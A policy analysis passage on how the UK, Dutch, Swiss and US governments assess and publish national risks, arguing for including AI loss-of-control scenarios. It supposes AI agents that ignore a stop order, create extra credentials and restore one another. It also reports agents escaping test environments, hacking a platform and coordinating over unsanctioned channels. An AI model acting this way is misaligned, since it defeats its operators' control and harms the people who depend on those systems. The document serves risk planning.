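The best argument against trying to define a worst plausible case for "loss of control" is that the term covers too much. It could mean an agent that ignores a stop command for an hour, or AI systems that permanently take over decisions from humanity. Experts disagree about whether a permanent takeover is plausible, so the scenario would depend heavily on which experts the officials consulted. The scenario they chose might then shape plans for years, as the choice of influenza did for pandemic planning.

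Emergency planners could also do little in the most extreme case, where people never regain control of AI, because stockpiles and response teams would be of little use. Prevention would have to come earlier, through testing, regulation and the developers' own precautions. An entry in a register of emergencies might direct attention to the response instead.

Neither argument rules out a more limited scenario. Suppose a software company's AI agents manage records for 200 British organisations, including a dozen hospital groups. The company orders the agents to stop, but they have created extra login credentials and restore one another whenever engineers delete them. Hospitals work on paper for nine days. Delayed treatment leads to 60 deaths, and the costs reach £700 million.

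This scenario has a size, a place and a duration, as the register's method requires. On the 2025 bands, its deaths and costs would both score 3 ("moderate"). Planners could use it to practise decisions that an ordinary IT outage would not require, such as whether to disconnect 200 organisations at once when some are treating patients.

The likelihood would be much harder to settle. But the 2026 register's entry for digital resilience failure already spans three classes of both likelihood and impact, so officials evidently think an entry can be useful despite such a wide range. The register also gives each score a confidence rating, and officials could assign a low one to this likelihood.

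Including a scenario in the classified assessment would also have practical consequences. The UK Government says a substantial change to a risk makes it a priority for national exercises, and the teams drawing up the October plans will need something specific to rehearse in any case. They would also need to know who was in charge, since the plans involve several bodies. Every risk in the national assessment has a lead department.

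The main danger of the limited scenario is false reassurance. A "moderate" score would rate loss of control the same as an attack on a data centre, and ministers might assume that score covers the whole problem. To reduce this danger, officials could borrow from the Dutch and publish a short, unscored description of a case in which nobody regains control beside the scored nine-day incident. The description would also explain why experts disagree about that case.

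## What each government publishes and what it withholds

The Dutch and Swiss governments publish their scenarios, scores and methods. The UK publishes a version of a classified assessment. It also has a separate register of AI risks, which it promised to publish in 2024 but appears to have kept private. The US documents vary widely in how much they reveal.

### The UK's classified and public versions

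The NRR has long had a classified counterpart. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015) was the public version of a document then called the National Risk Assessment. The two differed in structure and content until the 2023 edition, when the Cabinet Office aligned them and used the same method for both. The Cabinet Office also declassified more information than before and adopted a "transparent by default" policy. It now withholds highly sensitive information only in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons (Cabinet Office, 2023).

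In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government says that some highly sensitive areas are "not published or individually listed", so readers cannot tell what they are. The public register has no entry for loss of control over AI, but nobody outside government can tell whether the classified assessment has one.

The register also contains more about the results than the reasoning. Each entry has a scenario and scores, and the 2026 edition adds information on response capabilities and the consequences that different risks share. The Cabinet Office asks eight expert panels to challenge the assessments before publication, but the register contains only the final scores, so readers cannot see whether a panel thought a department had underestimated a risk.

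The government wrote the 2026 guide for people new to the register. It explains the method and describes six risks in more detail: a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, hostile states, water outages, power cuts, terrorism and flooding. Defence Online (2026) reported that the government is also planning a preparedness campaign for households, with material for schools and colleges.

The UK Government keeps several related documents internal. One is the National Capabilities Assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that officials examined 23 response capabilities for it in 2026 and had a separate team challenge the findings. The government also has internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk.

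| Internal document | Subject | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment | Acute risks | National Risk Register, July 2026 |
| Classified Chronic Risks Analysis | Chronic risks | Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 |
| AI risk register | AI risks of all kinds | None known |
| National Capabilities Assessment | Readiness for the worst-case scenarios | None known |
| Central operational plans | Roles in each catastrophic emergency | None known |

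### The classified assessment changes faster

The government published editions of the register in 2020, 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, the last three about a year and a half apart. Officials update the NSRA several times a year and can reassess a single risk whenever new evidence appears. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on this continuous process.

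The UK government promises new editions of the register only "at appropriate intervals", so readers do not know when to expect the next one. It has promised a new Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029, when the current edition's AI chapter would be four years old.

Officials could revise the classified score for a cyberattack several times in the 18 months between the last two editions of the register, but a water company relying on the public register had to wait for the new edition. AI can change a lot in that time. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that tests by the AI Security Institute showed the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend. At the five-month doubling rate,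 the length grew about twelvefold between the two editions.

In July, the month the 2026 edition appeared, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what the government thought of the incident and whether the reporting requirements were adequate.

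Narayan's statement covered this and other incidents, including ones at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. All the incidents began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. They are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fail in a well-run hospital or power company, but they are some of the best evidence available, and most of it came too late for the register.

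By October, the Cabinet Office was writing publicly about "AI loss of control risk", but an organisation that read only the register would not have known the government was worried about it.

### The science department's AI risk register

The UK government has a register of AI risks that includes loss of control. In autumn 2023, the science department set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, to maintain it. Feryal Clark, answering for the department in September 2024, said the register identified individual risks and helped the government reduce their likelihood and impact.

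In February 2026, Jarvis said that it covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security and defence to the economy and society. It therefore combines risks that the government's public documents divide into acute and chronic. Saqib Bhatti said in a written answer in 2024 that the team also studies factors that affect many risks at once, such as model capabilities. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log their own AI risks and share them with the team.

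The previous government promised to publish the register. When an MP asked how many risks it contained, the department gave no number but said publication would begin in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). A new government took office after the general election that July. In December, Lord Vallance told a member of the House of Lords only that ministers were "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks.

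No public version appears to have followed. Outsiders learn about the register mainly from short written answers like these, which give no scenarios or scores. Responsibility for AI has also moved. Narayan now works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and it is unclear which maintains the register.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has been much more open about its specialist assessment. In June 2026, it published the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, which uses techniques developed for the NSRA and looks five years ahead. The HSRA covers seven themes, including respiratory infections and environmental hazards, and gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. UKHSA intends it to complement the NRR with more detail on health.

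Some of the scenarios would be useful models for AI. UKHSA included one on declining childhood immunisation as well as one on a new coronavirus pandemic. Many AI risks are gradual trends, and the immunisation example shows that a scenario can be written about a trend of this kind.

UKHSA published only a selection of health risks and called it a starting point. The government could do the same for AI, beginning with accidents and harm to the economy. However, the AI risk register also covers national security and defence, and probably contains more material that could help an attacker.

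### What Dutch and Swiss readers can check

The Dutch publish much more of their reasoning. The main report of the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid summarises nine theme reports, and a separate report covers the Caribbean part of the kingdom. The theme reports contain the scenarios, their scores, relevant developments and slumbering threats, and a method guide explains the criteria. A reader who doubts a scenario's place on the risk diagram can look up what the experts assumed and how they scored each kind of harm.

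The network includes two intelligence services, so their involvement does not prevent this much openness. The services may still withhold the evidence behind some judgements.

Publication has helped outsiders examine the network's work. When the Dutch Safety Board investigated the response to Covid-19, it discussed at length a pandemic scenario that the network had written earlier. The network also has some independence from the ministries whose policies its findings might reflect badly on, whereas in the UK the equivalent ministries write the assessments.

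The weakness of the Dutch system is that it is updated slowly. The network published comprehensive analyses in 2016, 2019 and 2022, a pace that would have put the next one in 2025. But the 2022 analysis is still the official framework, and it is unclear whether a successor is under way. The foreign ministry's security strategy, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030*, warns of AI systems that behave unpredictably and raise questions about human control, but the analysis that the strategy relies on contains no score for this risk.

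Switzerland is similarly open. The Federal Office for Civil Protection publishes its full method, a risk report with the position of each scored hazard, and a brochure for the public. It also publishes files on individual hazards that describe the scenarios and their consequences. A canton or a railway company can take one of these scenarios, change the assumptions and use it in an exercise.

Infrequent updates are a problem here too. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the roughly five years between Swiss editions. The trend may not last that long, but even much slower growth could make a Swiss score for an AI-assisted cyberattack obsolete well before the next edition.

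### What the United States has released

The Department of Homeland Security classified the full results of the Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 and released a summary. The summary lists the events that officials studied and their general findings but omits the detailed estimates, so readers cannot compare them. The Annual Threat Assessment is the most regularly updated of the American documents. It gives the intelligence agencies' judgements but leaves out most of the intelligence behind them.

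RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risk explains its reasoning and cites published work, which makes it easier to challenge, but critics may have to wait ten years for a corrected version.

The National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in March 2025 could have filled part of this gap, but the White House appears not to have published one. The register was meant to quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure, and to guide private and state investment as well as federal budgets. Companies and states would struggle to use it that way unless they could read at least part of it. The order mentions cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as risks, but not AI. A finished register might still cover AI through cyberattacks, as the British one does.

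### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. A scenario that named a water company's control system, the flaw in it and the time needed to replace it would help an attacker. AI strengthens the case for secrecy, because many more people may now be able to exploit technical details that once only experts could use.

Officials may also be more candid in private, since a department that had to publish all its failings would have more reason to play them down. Companies might tell the government less about their weaknesses if they expected competitors to read about them. This matters for AI because the government depends on developers for much of its information about new models.

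These arguments are weaker for accidents than for attacks. Publishing a scenario in which an AI agent cuts off the water supply by mistake would not make the mistake more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their incidents from the summer, and the AI Security Institute published the results of its own investigation while it tightened its security.

### The case for openness

Publication lets outsiders find errors. CLTR could trace the fatality rate in the British pandemic scenario to a 2011 influenza strategy because the government had published the figure in the National Risk Register. Nobody outside government can check the assumptions in the AI risk register in the same way.

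Publishing a risk assessment leads to corrections only if outside experts read it closely and officials take their objections seriously. The UK had published a national register since 2008, but its planners were still relying on an influenza scenario when Covid-19 arrived.

The people who must deal with emergencies also need the information. In 2023 the UK Government justified greater openness by saying that it could not tackle the country's risks alone. England has 38 local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and other bodies plan for emergencies in their areas. Within central government, the Cabinet Office is introducing a digital platform that lets officials search the classified assessment and see how emergencies might coincide. Private companies have only the public documents to use when deciding what to let an AI agent control.

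Such companies cannot assume that existing rules will protect them. Narayan said the organisations affected by the summer's incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Other companies could learn from a published scenario what those standards had missed.

### Publishing at the speed of AI

Some parts of an assessment stay sensitive for longer than others. Revealing a software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, which may take days or months. A general account of how an AI agent got past its controls can be useful to other organisations immediately and for years afterwards. Officials could publish that account promptly and withhold the technical details until the flaw is fixed.

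British officials already reassess individual risks throughout the year, so they could publish each revised entry as they finish it, with a date and a short explanation of any change in the score. At present, most readers have to wait for a new edition.

Constant revision would disrupt local planning, because planners need scenarios that stay the same long enough to train staff and run exercises. A small change in a score rarely justifies rewriting a plan. The government could avoid much of this disruption by publishing interim updates only when new evidence changes a risk's position on the matrix or requires a different response.
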